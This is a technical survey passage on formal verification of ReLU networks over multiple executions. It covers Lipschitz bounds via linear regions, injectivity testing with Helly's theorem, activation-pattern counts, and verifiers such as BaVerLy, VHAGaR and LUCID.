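Suppose all $k$ inputs have the same known activation pattern. Every copy then computes $N(x) = Ax + c$ with the same matrix $A$ and vector $c$, so any two of the inputs satisfy

$$N(x) - N(x') = A(x - x').$$

The vector $c$ cancels, and there is no relaxation error because this is an equation. If $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ consist of linear constraints, a linear program can check each constraint in $\Psi$. Its variables are the $k$ inputs, which must satisfy $\Phi$ and lie in the region. It maximises how far the outputs break the constraint, and the constraint holds if that maximum is not positive. Extra copies make the program larger but add no cases. Wurm proves a similar result for networks that use only the identity activation and so have a single pattern. Checking their robustness around a given point takes polynomial time, as long as distances are linear.

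For global robustness, the largest difference in an output is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values in that output's row of $A$, if the region is wide enough to contain inputs that differ by $\epsilon$ in every coordinate. With the row $(3, -2)$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the largest difference is 0.5.

A linear program can still check each constraint when the copies have different activation patterns, as long as each pattern is known. Copy $i$ then computes $A_i x_i + c_i$, and the constants $c_i$ no longer cancel.

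A verifier can assume that the copies share an activation pattern when its bounds show that every neuron is stable on the domain. This condition is hard to meet. Fukuda and colleagues found about 17 unstable ReLUs on average even when they perturbed only an eighth of the input dimensions around an image. If some neurons are unstable, the verifier has to prove from the input relation that the copies agree on them. For example, if a neuron's input is at least 0.2 in one copy and differs by at most 0.1 in the other, the neuron is on in both.

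No such proof exists for global robustness on a connected domain if some neuron switches phase there, because two inputs on opposite sides of the switch can be arbitrarily close. Checking only pairs with equal patterns can then miss violations. Take

$$N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = |x|.$$

Within each of its two regions, different inputs give different outputs, but $N(1) = N(-1)$, so the network isn't injective.

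### Following the segment between two inputs

For Lipschitz continuity, checking each region separately is enough even when the patterns differ. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two inputs in a convex domain, so that the straight segment between them stays inside it. The segment passes through finitely many regions. If a share $\lambda_i$ of its length lies in region $i$, where the network's matrix is $A_i$, then adding up the changes gives

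$$N(x') - N(x) = \sum_i \lambda_i A_i (x' - x).$$

The shares add up to 1, so the total change is a weighted average of what the individual matrices would give. Write $\|A\|$ for the largest factor by which $A$ can stretch a vector. Then

$$\|N(x') - N(x)\| \le \max_i \|A_i\| \cdot \|x' - x\|.$$

The Lipschitz constant therefore can't exceed the largest norm of any region's matrix. It equals that norm, because two inputs inside the region whose matrix has the largest norm can differ in the direction that matrix stretches most.

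The two-neuron network from Swisa and Katz has three linear regions on its domain. The last column gives the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which is the right gradient norm when the maximum norm is used for input distance.

| Region | Output $y$ | Gradient | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 \le 0$ | $0$ | $(0, 0)$ | 0 |
| $0 \le x_1 \le x_2$ | $-2x_1$ | $(-2, 0)$ | 2 |
| $x_1 \ge 0,\ x_1 \ge x_2$ | $-x_1 - x_2$ | $(-1, -1)$ | 2 |

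A third of the segment from $(-0.5, 0.5)$ to $(1, 0.5)$ lies in each region. Along it, the output changes at rates of 0, $-2$ and $-1$, which average to $-1$, so the output falls by 1.5 over the segment's length of 1.5. Since no region has a norm above 2, inputs 0.1 apart have outputs within 0.2 of each other. This bound is exact, while linked triangle relaxations give 1.77 and difference variables give 0.3. Checking pairs of regions would also be exact, but it would mean checking nine ordered pairs instead of three regions.

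The saving grows with the number of regions. A layer of 100 neurons with two inputs has up to 5,051 regions, so a verifier would compute at most 5,051 norms instead of examining up to about 25.5 million pairs. Froese and colleagues (2026) use the same fact to compute Lipschitz constants in time $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ times a polynomial, assuming that the norm can be evaluated in polynomial time. The exponent contains $d$, as it does for one execution, rather than $2d$, the dimension of the relation. The problem remains NP-hard when the input dimension can grow.

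One segment meets far fewer regions than the whole domain contains. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, prove that a ReLU network with hidden layers of widths $n_1, \dots, n_L$ has at most

$$\prod_{l=1}^{L} (n_l + 1)$$

affine pieces along a segment, whatever the input dimension. On each piece left by the earlier layers, a neuron's input is affine in the position along the segment, so it crosses zero at most once, and $n_l$ neurons cut the piece into at most $n_l + 1$. For an ACAS Xu network this allows about $1.8 \times 10^{10}$ pieces. Applying the exact single-layer formula to each layer in turn allows about $1.8 \times 10^{38}$ regions in the whole input space (the earlier figure of $10^{51}$ ignored constants). Their exact counting algorithm makes these cuts one layer at a time. It can trace the change between two given inputs, but a Lipschitz proof has to cover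 every segment in the domain, so the verifier still needs a bound on the norm in every region.

The domain must be convex because the segment between any two inputs has to stay inside it. Suppose a network is constant on $[-1, -0.1]$, constant at a higher value on $[0.1, 1]$, and rises in between. If the domain consists of only the two outer intervals, the gradient is zero everywhere in the domain, but the output differs between the two intervals.

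### Monotonicity and rates of change

Monotonicity in a feature means that raising it, with the other features fixed, never lowers the output. The segment between two such inputs is parallel to the feature's axis, so the property holds exactly when the feature's entry in the gradient is non-negative in every region. If the entry is negative in some region, two inputs inside that region form a counterexample. In the table above, no gradient has a positive entry, so the output never increases with either input.

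The requirement that the other features agree is essential. Boetius and Leue also define monotonicity with two executions, but their formula constrains only the chosen feature and lets the others differ. Taken literally, it requires equal outputs for any two inputs with the same value of the chosen feature, so the output could depend only on that feature.

The segment argument works for any property that limits the rate of change in each direction, if the limit is the same at every distance and the average of any permitted rates is also permitted. Lipschitz continuity permits all rates up to a certain size, and monotonicity permits all non-negative rates, so both meet these conditions. Injectivity fails the second condition because it forbids only a rate of zero. For $|x|$, the rates $-1$ and $1$ are both permitted, but they average to 0 between $x=-1$ and $x=1$. Global robustness at a fixed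 distance fails the first condition.

### Injectivity of a ReLU layer

A single ReLU layer is injective exactly when it is injective on each region, although the general argument doesn't cover this case. Let $W$ be the weight matrix of a layer with $m$ neurons and $d$ inputs, with one row per neuron. Puthawala and colleagues show that one can set the biases to zero, and Froese and colleagues use their criterion for injectivity. The layer is injective if and only if the active rows of $W$ have rank $d$ in every region, which means that $d$ of them are linearly independent.

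If the active rows of some region have a rank lower than the input dimension, there is a direction in which none of their values change. Moving a little in that direction from a point inside the region leaves the layer's output the same, so the layer isn't injective.

For the converse, suppose two different inputs $x$ and $x'$ give the same output. If a neuron outputs the same positive number for both, its pre-activation is constant along the segment from $x$ to $x'$. If it outputs zero for both, its pre-activation is at most zero at the two ends and therefore everywhere between them. Either way, the neuron's output is constant along the segment. Some region contains part of the segment, and there every active row has zero product with $x' - x$, so the rank is below $d$.

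This argument needs the output of every neuron. In the example of $|x|$, the hidden layer is injective and maps 1 to $(1, 0)$ and $-1$ to $(0, 1)$. The output layer then adds the two values, so both inputs produce 1.

### The search for a region of low rank

One could test the rank in every region, but a layer has up to about $m^d$ of them. In their 2024 paper, Froese and colleagues search for a region of low rank in time $(d+1)^d$ multiplied by a polynomial. Their procedure keeps a list of rows that it assumes are active. The list is empty at first, and it restricts the search to inputs where every listed row is at least zero. These inputs form a cone. At each step the procedure does the following:

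1. It abandons the branch if the listed rows have rank $d$ or the cone contains only the origin.
2. It sets aside every unlisted row that is a linear combination of the listed ones, since such a row can't raise the rank.
3. It solves a linear program to look for an input in the cone where all remaining rows are negative. At such an input, the active rows have the same rank as the list, which is below $d$, so the layer isn't injective.
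4. If there is no such input, at least one remaining row is active at every point of the cone. The procedure picks at most $d+1$ rows for which this is still true and starts a branch for each, with that row added to the list.

If a region of low rank exists, at least one branch leads to such a region. The layer is therefore injective if every branch ends without reaching one.

Helly's theorem guarantees that $d+1$ rows are enough in the last step. The theorem is that if finitely many convex sets in $d$ dimensions have no point in common, then some $d+1$ or fewer of them also have none. Here each set contains the points of the cone where one row is negative, so the sets have no common point when every point of the cone has an active row. At most $d+1$ of these sets then have no common point, and the procedure branches on the corresponding rows. The theorem guarantees only that such rows exist.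 To find them in polynomial time, the procedure uses the dual of the linear program, which has a solution with at most $d+1$ non-zero entries.

Each step adds a row that is linearly independent of those already in the list, so no branch is more than $d$ steps deep. Without Helly's theorem, a step might have to branch on all $m$ rows, and the search tree could have about $m^d$ leaves instead of $(d+1)^d$.

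For example, take two input variables and the rows $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. The rows' products with an input can't all be negative at once, so the procedure branches, say on the first row. It then looks for an input where $x_1 \ge 0$ and the other two products are negative, such as $(2, -1)$. Only the first neuron is active there, so the rank is 1, and the inputs $(2, -1)$ and $(2, -0.5)$ both give the output $(2, 0, 0)$.

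With the four rows $(1, 0)$, $(-1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, the layer is injective. One of the first two rows is active at any input, so the procedure can branch on those two. In each branch, one of the last two rows is always active, so the procedure can branch again. All four resulting branches end because adding either of the last two rows brings the rank to 2.

The bound of $(d+1)^d$ is most useful for wide layers with few inputs. An injective layer needs at least $2d$ neurons, because the neurons active at a typical input $x$ are all off at $-x$. For a layer with 10 inputs and 20 neurons, $(d+1)^d$ is about $2.6 \times 10^{10}$, so trying all $2^{20}$ patterns (about a million) has a better worst-case bound than the search.

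The search can also prove a deep network injective by showing that each layer is, but this may fail for some injective networks because, as Froese and colleagues point out, a later layer only has to be injective on the values that earlier layers can produce. For example, a second layer whose weight matrix is the identity fails the rank test, because all its neurons are off when its inputs are negative. But the first layer never outputs a negative number, so the second layer passes those outputs on unchanged. Deciding injectivity exactly is harder for deeper networks.

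### A steep ramp

Testing regions separately also gives a sufficient condition for global robustness. If the largest norm is $K$ and $K\epsilon \le \delta$, then inputs at most $\epsilon$ apart have outputs at most $\delta$ apart. However, a globally robust network can fail this test.

Take the network

$$N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(10x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(10x - 0.1)$$

on $[-1, 1]$. It is 0 up to $x = 0$, rises with slope 10 until $x = 0.01$, and stays at 0.1 from there on. No two outputs differ by more than 0.1, so it satisfies global robustness with $\epsilon = \delta = 0.1$. Its Lipschitz constant is 10, however, so the test only bounds the output difference by $10 \times 0.1 = 1$, ten times the true maximum.

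The test calculates its bound as if the steepest slope continued for the full distance $\epsilon$, but here that slope lasts for only a tenth of the distance. For $\epsilon$ up to 0.01, both inputs can lie on the ramp, so the test is exact. As $\epsilon$ increases beyond 0.01, the test's bound keeps growing while the true maximum stays at 0.1.

For this one ramp, the output range of 0.1 would be enough to prove the property. But if a network has ten such ramps, one every 0.2, each raising the output by another 0.1, the range is 1. Two inputs 0.1 apart can still span only one ramp, so the property holds, but neither the range nor the slope is enough to prove it.

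Difference variables also give a bound of 1 for the single ramp, and splitting on the sign of the difference doesn't improve it. Deciding the phases of both copies gives the exact answer, and the network's three regions form only nine ordered pairs. For larger networks, a verifier can try the slope test first. If that test fails, it can then check pairs of regions or use branch and bound on both copies.

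### How many patterns trained networks have

Methods that list regions need time roughly proportional to the number of regions a network actually has. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) notes that several algorithms start from one region and move to its neighbours until they have found them all. If trained networks have few regions, these algorithms can finish even when the worst-case count is enormous.

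An early argument that they do comes from Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*. They study networks with random weights and biases, $M$ neurons in total and $d$ inputs, where $M \ge d$. Under certain conditions on the weights and biases, the average number of activation patterns per unit of volume in a large enough cube is at most

$$\frac{(TM)^d}{d!}.$$

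The constant $T$ depends on how steep the neurons' functions are and how concentrated the biases are. Depth can matter only through $T$, whereas in the worst case the count grows exponentially with depth. A less formal argument suggests about $M^d/d!$ patterns over the whole input space, the same as for a single layer with $M$ neurons.

$T$ is not guaranteed to stay small during training, so they also counted patterns in digit classifiers at different points in training. They took the counts on planes through the origin and two training images, and averaged them over ten training runs. Over 20 epochs, the number started near $M^2/2$, fell slightly, then recovered, and never grew exponentially.

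If an ACAS Xu network follows the same formula, its 300 neurons and five inputs give about $2 \times 10^{10}$ patterns. A computer that checks a million patterns per second would finish in less than six hours, but checking every pair of patterns at the same rate would take about 13 million years. These figures extrapolate the formula to a trained network, but they show how much time a verifier can save by checking regions separately.

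Qi and colleagues report newer and more exact counts. They trained small networks on random points with random labels and listed every linear region inside a box. The table shows the average counts over five runs for networks with two inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons.

| Training points | Regions before training | Regions after 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 4,229 |
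| 1,000 | 1,153 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 41 |

The largest count is far below the bound of about 148 million regions that the layer-by-layer argument gives for this architecture. It is also below $M^2/2$, which is 4,608 for 96 neurons. With 4,229 regions, a verifier would check 4,229 gradients for a Lipschitz proof, while two free inputs would give about 18 million pairs of regions.

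Networks of the same width with three inputs had about 12,660 regions before training. After 100 epochs, they had 12,209 when trained on 10,000 points and 6,163 when trained on 100,000. The worst-case limit is about $1.7 \times 10^{11}$.

Qi and colleagues conclude that harder tasks lead to fewer regions. The table supports this only from 500 points upwards, since the count rises between 200 and 500. The lowest counts also come from networks that failed to learn. With 10,000 points, the network formed no useful decision boundary, so its 41 regions are little evidence about networks that someone would want to verify. The count also depends on the training method. With 5,000 points, it was 452 after 10,000 epochs in the standard setup and 962 after the same number with a different optimiser.

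Boetius and Leue suggest that low pattern counts may have made global verification feasible, citing Hanin and Rolnick. The counts support this for networks with few inputs but not for image classifiers, because the formula for random networks still has the number of inputs in the exponent. With 784 inputs and 1,000 neurons, even a single layer can have almost all $2^{1000}$ patterns, so the formula rules out very little. Counts on a plane through image space don't show whether global verification is feasible either, since a verifier has to cover all 784 dimensions.

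Branch and bound also isn't necessarily faster when there are fewer patterns, because a single bound can settle many of them. Neither Hanin and Rolnick nor Qi and colleagues measured verification time, so their counts don't show whether networks with fewer patterns are faster to verify.

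## Shared perturbations and separable properties

Some properties of $k$ executions need no joint analysis, because a verifier can check one execution at a time. The simplest case is a separable property, in which both relations split into separate conditions on each execution:

$$\Phi = \phi_1(x_1) \wedge \dots \wedge \phi_k(x_k), \qquad \Psi = \psi_1(N(x_1)) \wedge \dots \wedge \psi_k(N(x_k)).$$

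If every $\phi_i$ allows at least one input, the property holds exactly when all $k$ single-input claims hold. If one claim fails, its counterexample, combined with any allowed inputs for the other executions, violates the whole property. Verification therefore takes $k$ single-input queries. With $u$ unstable neurons per copy, there are at most $k \cdot 2^u$ cases instead of $2^{ku}$.

Even when the inputs are linked, checking each claim requires only one copy of the network, as long as $\Psi$ is a list of separate conditions joined by "and". This is because claim $i$ depends only on the values that $x_i$ takes in allowed tuples. For example, requiring all $k$ images to keep their correct classes under every common perturbation is the same as requiring each image to be robust on its own.

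Banerjee and Singh write $\Psi$ in this "and" form in their general definition, and Suresh and colleagues repeat it. Taken literally, the definition covers only properties that can be verified without linking the executions. The properties they verify are different, because they concern whether at least one image survives, or how many do.

### Sharing work between separate queries

Checking $k$ inputs separately can take less than $k$ times as long as checking one. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) presents BaVerLy, a complete verifier that decides local robustness for many images in small batches. It runs one copy of the network on a region that covers the neighbourhoods of several images, rather than building a product network.

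Merging the neighbourhoods at the input works badly because the merged region would contain many irrelevant inputs. Even the two closest images in the handwritten-digit test set differ by 0.33 in some pixel, which is usually far more than $\epsilon$. BaVerLy therefore analyses each neighbourhood separately up to a middle layer and merges them there. It batches images with the same class and similar activation patterns. If the joint proof fails, the solver identifies one neighbourhood that may not be robust. BaVerLy analyses that one alone and continues with the rest of the batch.

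A merged region can leave more neurons unstable. With 10 unstable neurons per image, five separate queries have at most 5,120 cases. Batching the five lowers this maximum only if merging adds no more than two unstable neurons, since 12 neurons give 4,096 cases and 13 give 8,192. In the experiments, BaVerLy was 2.3 times as fast as one-by-one verification on average. In the best case it was 4.1 times as fast and cut the total time from 24 hours to 6.

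### What separate analysis loses

Suppose a shared perturbation is a single number $\delta$ between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, so $\epsilon = 0.1$. The network misclassifies one input only when $\delta > 0.05$ and another only when $\delta < -0.05$.

Separate analysis certifies neither input, because the network misclassifies the first at $\delta = 0.1$ and the second at $\delta = -0.1$, so it can't guarantee any correct answers. Joint analysis proves that at least one answer is always right, because the first error requires $\delta$ above 0.05, the second requires $\delta$ below $-0.05$, and both inputs share the same $\delta$. With fifty inputs of each kind, joint analysis raises the guarantee from 0 to 50 correct answers out of 100.

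Separate analysis is correct when an attacker may choose a different perturbation for each input. Requiring the same perturbation for both inputs changes the result only in some cases. For $\epsilon$ up to 0.05, separate analysis already certifies both inputs. If the network instead misclassified both inputs when $\delta > 0.05$, joint analysis could not guarantee a correct answer either.

### Regions under a common perturbation

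With $k$ fixed inputs under a common perturbation, the relation dimension stays at $d$, so the region formula gives

$$O\big((kn)^{(\ell-1)d}\big).$$

For fixed $d$ and $\ell$, this is polynomial in $k$. With one hidden layer ($\ell = 2$), $n = 100$ neurons, $d = 2$ and $k = 5$, it gives $500^2 = 250{,}000$ regions, ignoring constants. Five free inputs would give about $10^{20}$ regions.

A single hidden layer allows a more exact count. Each neuron has the same weights in every copy, and moving from one fixed input to another only shifts the point at which it switches. Its $k$ switching lines are therefore parallel and never cross. The number of regions is at most

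$$\sum_{i=0}^{\min(d,n)} \binom{n}{i} k^i,$$

which is 124,251 in the example. The table compares this with separate queries and with free inputs for the same layer.

| $k$ | Separate queries, total regions | Common perturbation | Free inputs, all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,051 | 5,051 | 5,051 |
| 5 | 25,255 | 124,251 | $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ |
| 10 | 50,510 | 496,001 | $1.1 \times 10^{37}$ |
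| 50 | 252,550 | 12,380,001 | $1.5 \times 10^{185}$ |

Under a common perturbation, doubling $k$ roughly quadruples the number of regions, because the leading term is $k^d$ and $d$ is 2.

For images, the same growth rate is still steep, because the polynomial in $k$ can have a degree in the hundreds or thousands. A handwritten-digit image has 784 pixels, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. With $d = 784$ and one hidden layer, doubling $k$ multiplies the value of the general formula by $2^{784}$, or about $10^{236}$.

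When the layer has fewer neurons than the image has pixels, the exact count is $(k+1)^n$, because the $k$ copies of a neuron switch in a fixed order and so have only $k + 1$ possible combinations of phases. For five images and 100 neurons this is $6^{100}$, or about $10^{78}$, which is smaller than the $2^{500}$, or about $10^{150}$, for free inputs but still far too large to enumerate. A small $\epsilon$ can reduce the count much further by making most of the neurons stable.

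Some perturbations of images have few dimensions. Changing the brightness of a whole image adds the same number to every pixel, so $d$ becomes 1. Five fixed images and 100 neurons then give at most 501 regions, if we ignore the clipping of pixels that become too bright or too dark.

### How the number of inputs affects the proof

RACoon and RABBit reduce $k$ before the joint analysis by setting aside the images they can certify individually. Each of these images always adds one to the number that survive the worst perturbation, and Banerjee and Singh prove that dropping it loses no precision. If 40 of the 50 images in the two-dimensional example are safe, the joint analysis has 496,001 regions instead of 12,380,001.

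The requirement that no perturbation fools the network on all $k$ images becomes easier to satisfy as $k$ grows, because the same perturbation must fool the network on each added image too. Once a verifier has proved the property for two images, it holds for every larger set that contains them. Likewise, each added image adds a constraint to the linear program in RACoon, so the minimum $t^*$ can only rise or stay the same. The requirement that all $k$ images keep their correct class becomes harder to satisfy as $k$ grows, because a single misclassified image violates it.

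However, a proof about a larger set guarantees less about each image. A proof for a set of ten images guarantees only that at least one of them survives any given perturbation. To show that at least nine survive, a verifier must rule out a common perturbation for each of the 45 pairs. More generally, showing that at most $m$ images fail together means checking every set of $m + 1$ images. A set of $k$ images has $2^k - 1$ non-empty subsets, which is 31 for five images and about $10^{15}$ for fifty.

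Small subsets of the images are more useful when the perturbation has few dimensions. Suppose the verifier has one fixed linear lower bound on each image's margin. The perturbations that make an image's bound negative then form a convex set. By Helly's theorem, if the bounds can prove the property for all $k$ images, they can prove it for some $d + 1$ or fewer of them, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. A brightness change has one dimension, so some pair of images is enough. For 784 independently changing pixels, the theorem guarantees only that 785 images are enough. The theorem doesn't apply to the network's exact behaviour, because the perturbations that fool the network on an image may not form a convex set. For example, an image might lose its correct class when brightened or darkened but keep it when unchanged.

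### Known perturbations of unknown inputs

Knowing the kind of perturbation can also help when the input isn't fixed. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) presents VHAGaR, a verifier built around this idea. VHAGaR measures confidence as the gap between the chosen class's score and the next highest score. For a given class and kind of perturbation, it looks for the smallest gap that guarantees the perturbation can't change the network's answer.

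VHAGaR encodes two copies of the network as a mixed-integer program, one for an arbitrary image and one for its perturbed version. It then searches for the largest lead at which the perturbation still changes the class. If it runs out of time, it returns a lower and an upper bound on that lead. The lower bound comes from a counterexample, and the network is proved robust for any lead above the upper bound.

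The perturbation determines $D$, the number of dimensions of the set of image pairs. If it blackens a fixed square, the first image determines the second, so $D = d$, the number of dimensions of a single image. A brightness change adds one dimension, so $D = d + 1$. If every pixel can change independently by up to $\epsilon$, then $D = 2d$.

**Dependencies between copies.** Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen explain the method with a $4 \times 4$ image, a network of six ReLUs, and a perturbation that blackens one corner pixel. Three of the four first-layer neurons don't take that pixel as input, so they have the same value and phase in both copies. The fourth has a positive weight on it, so blackening the pixel can only lower the neuron's value. In the next layer, one neuron's value can only fall and the other's can only rise.

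Across two copies of the network, each neuron normally has four combinations of on and off phases, so six neurons have $4^6 = 4{,}096$. A neuron with equal values in both copies has only two. A neuron whose value is known to be at least as large in one copy as in the other has three, because it can't be off in that copy and on in the other. With three neurons of each kind, $2^3 \times 3^3 = 216$ combinations remain.

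VHAGaR passes such relations from layer to layer by checking the signs of the weights. If this leaves a relation undecided, it can compare the neurons' bounds or solve a small optimisation problem for the difference between the two copies. It does so only for matching neurons because testing every pair would take too long. For an image shifted by one pixel, it matches each neuron with its shifted neighbour.

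A separate attack on the network speeds up the search. It starts from many images with different confidence levels and looks for confident answers that the perturbation can still change. The most confident one it finds gives the solver a lower bound, so the solver can discard every case with a smaller lead. The attack also provides initial guesses for the ReLU phases.

The tests used six classifiers of digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, with 20 to 2,077 neurons. With a three-hour time limit, the average gap between the bounds was 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou. These figures appear to be in score units, because averaging the published results in those units gives about 1.8 and 170.

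The comparison makes Marabou look worse than necessary. In every published row, its upper bound exceeds 100% of the largest lead the network can produce for any input. Capping those bounds at 100% would reduce its average gap to about 84 percentage points, compared with about 3 for VHAGaR. Marabou was also designed for yes-or-no questions, so Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen had to add a binary search. They could not compare VHAGaR with the interleaved method from Wang, Huang and Zhu because its code was not available.

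One pair of results also seems inconsistent. For a small patch on a digit classifier, Marabou's lower bound is 24%, while VHAGaR's lower and upper bounds are both 13%. If both tools averaged over the same classes, at least one of these figures must be wrong.

A test of VHAGaR's components gives clearer evidence about the dependencies. The table shows the time in minutes for five of the six settings.

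| Perturbation and network | Two copies only | With dependencies | With dependencies and attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness up to 0.1, 100 neurons | 34.6 | 18 | 9.2 |
| Brightness up to 1, 550 neurons | 91 | 53 | 44 |
| Black $3 \times 3$ square, 550 neurons | 180, unfinished | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Patch up to $3 \times 3$, 550 neurons | 180, unfinished | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Shift by three pixels each way, 550 neurons | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

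Dependencies made the solver at least 200 times as fast for the black square and the patch, but only about twice as fast for brightness. This fits how dependencies work, because a small square leaves many early neurons unchanged, whereas a brightness change can affect all of them. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen report an average speedup of 78.6 for the full method. The square and the patch account for almost all of it, since the other four speedups are between 2 and 5.

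The component test does not cover perturbations that change every pixel independently, which fix neither equalities nor directions at the input. For changes of up to 0.05, the bounds on the 550-neuron digit classifier were still 23% and 44% after three hours. On the 2,077-neuron classifier, however, VHAGaR found the answer to within a percentage point in 4.9 minutes, so neither the type of perturbation nor the network's size predicts the time well.

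These experiments also qualify a 2026 statement by Athavale and colleagues that global robustness verifiers were limited to networks with at most tens of neurons. VHAGaR handles a similar property on much larger networks, although it measures confidence by raw scores and sometimes leaves a wide gap.

### Thousands of related networks

The later *Guarding the Privacy of Label-Only Access to Neural Network Classifiers* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) compares different networks on one input. Its tool, LUCID, covers a network trained on a full dataset and every network trained on the same data with one person's record removed, of which there are often several thousand. If all these networks give an input the same class, that class reveals nothing about whether any one record was used in training.

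LUCID computes the highest confidence at which any of these networks disagrees with the original. This is the largest of the maxima found by pairing each network with the original, so the property separates into pairs and no single problem has to contain thousands of copies. Checking thousands of pairs would still take a long time, so LUCID groups similar networks and analyses each group as a single "hyper-network" that covers them all. If the result is too loose, it splits the group into smaller ones. It also bounds the differences between matching neurons and relaxes the neurons whose differences are small.

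The tool then adds random noise only to answers whose confidence is at or below the computed limit. On four datasets, fully protecting the individuals in the training set reduced accuracy by 1.4% on average. Existing privacy-preserving training methods reduced it by 12.7%, but they protect the individuals in any possible training set, which is a stronger guarantee.
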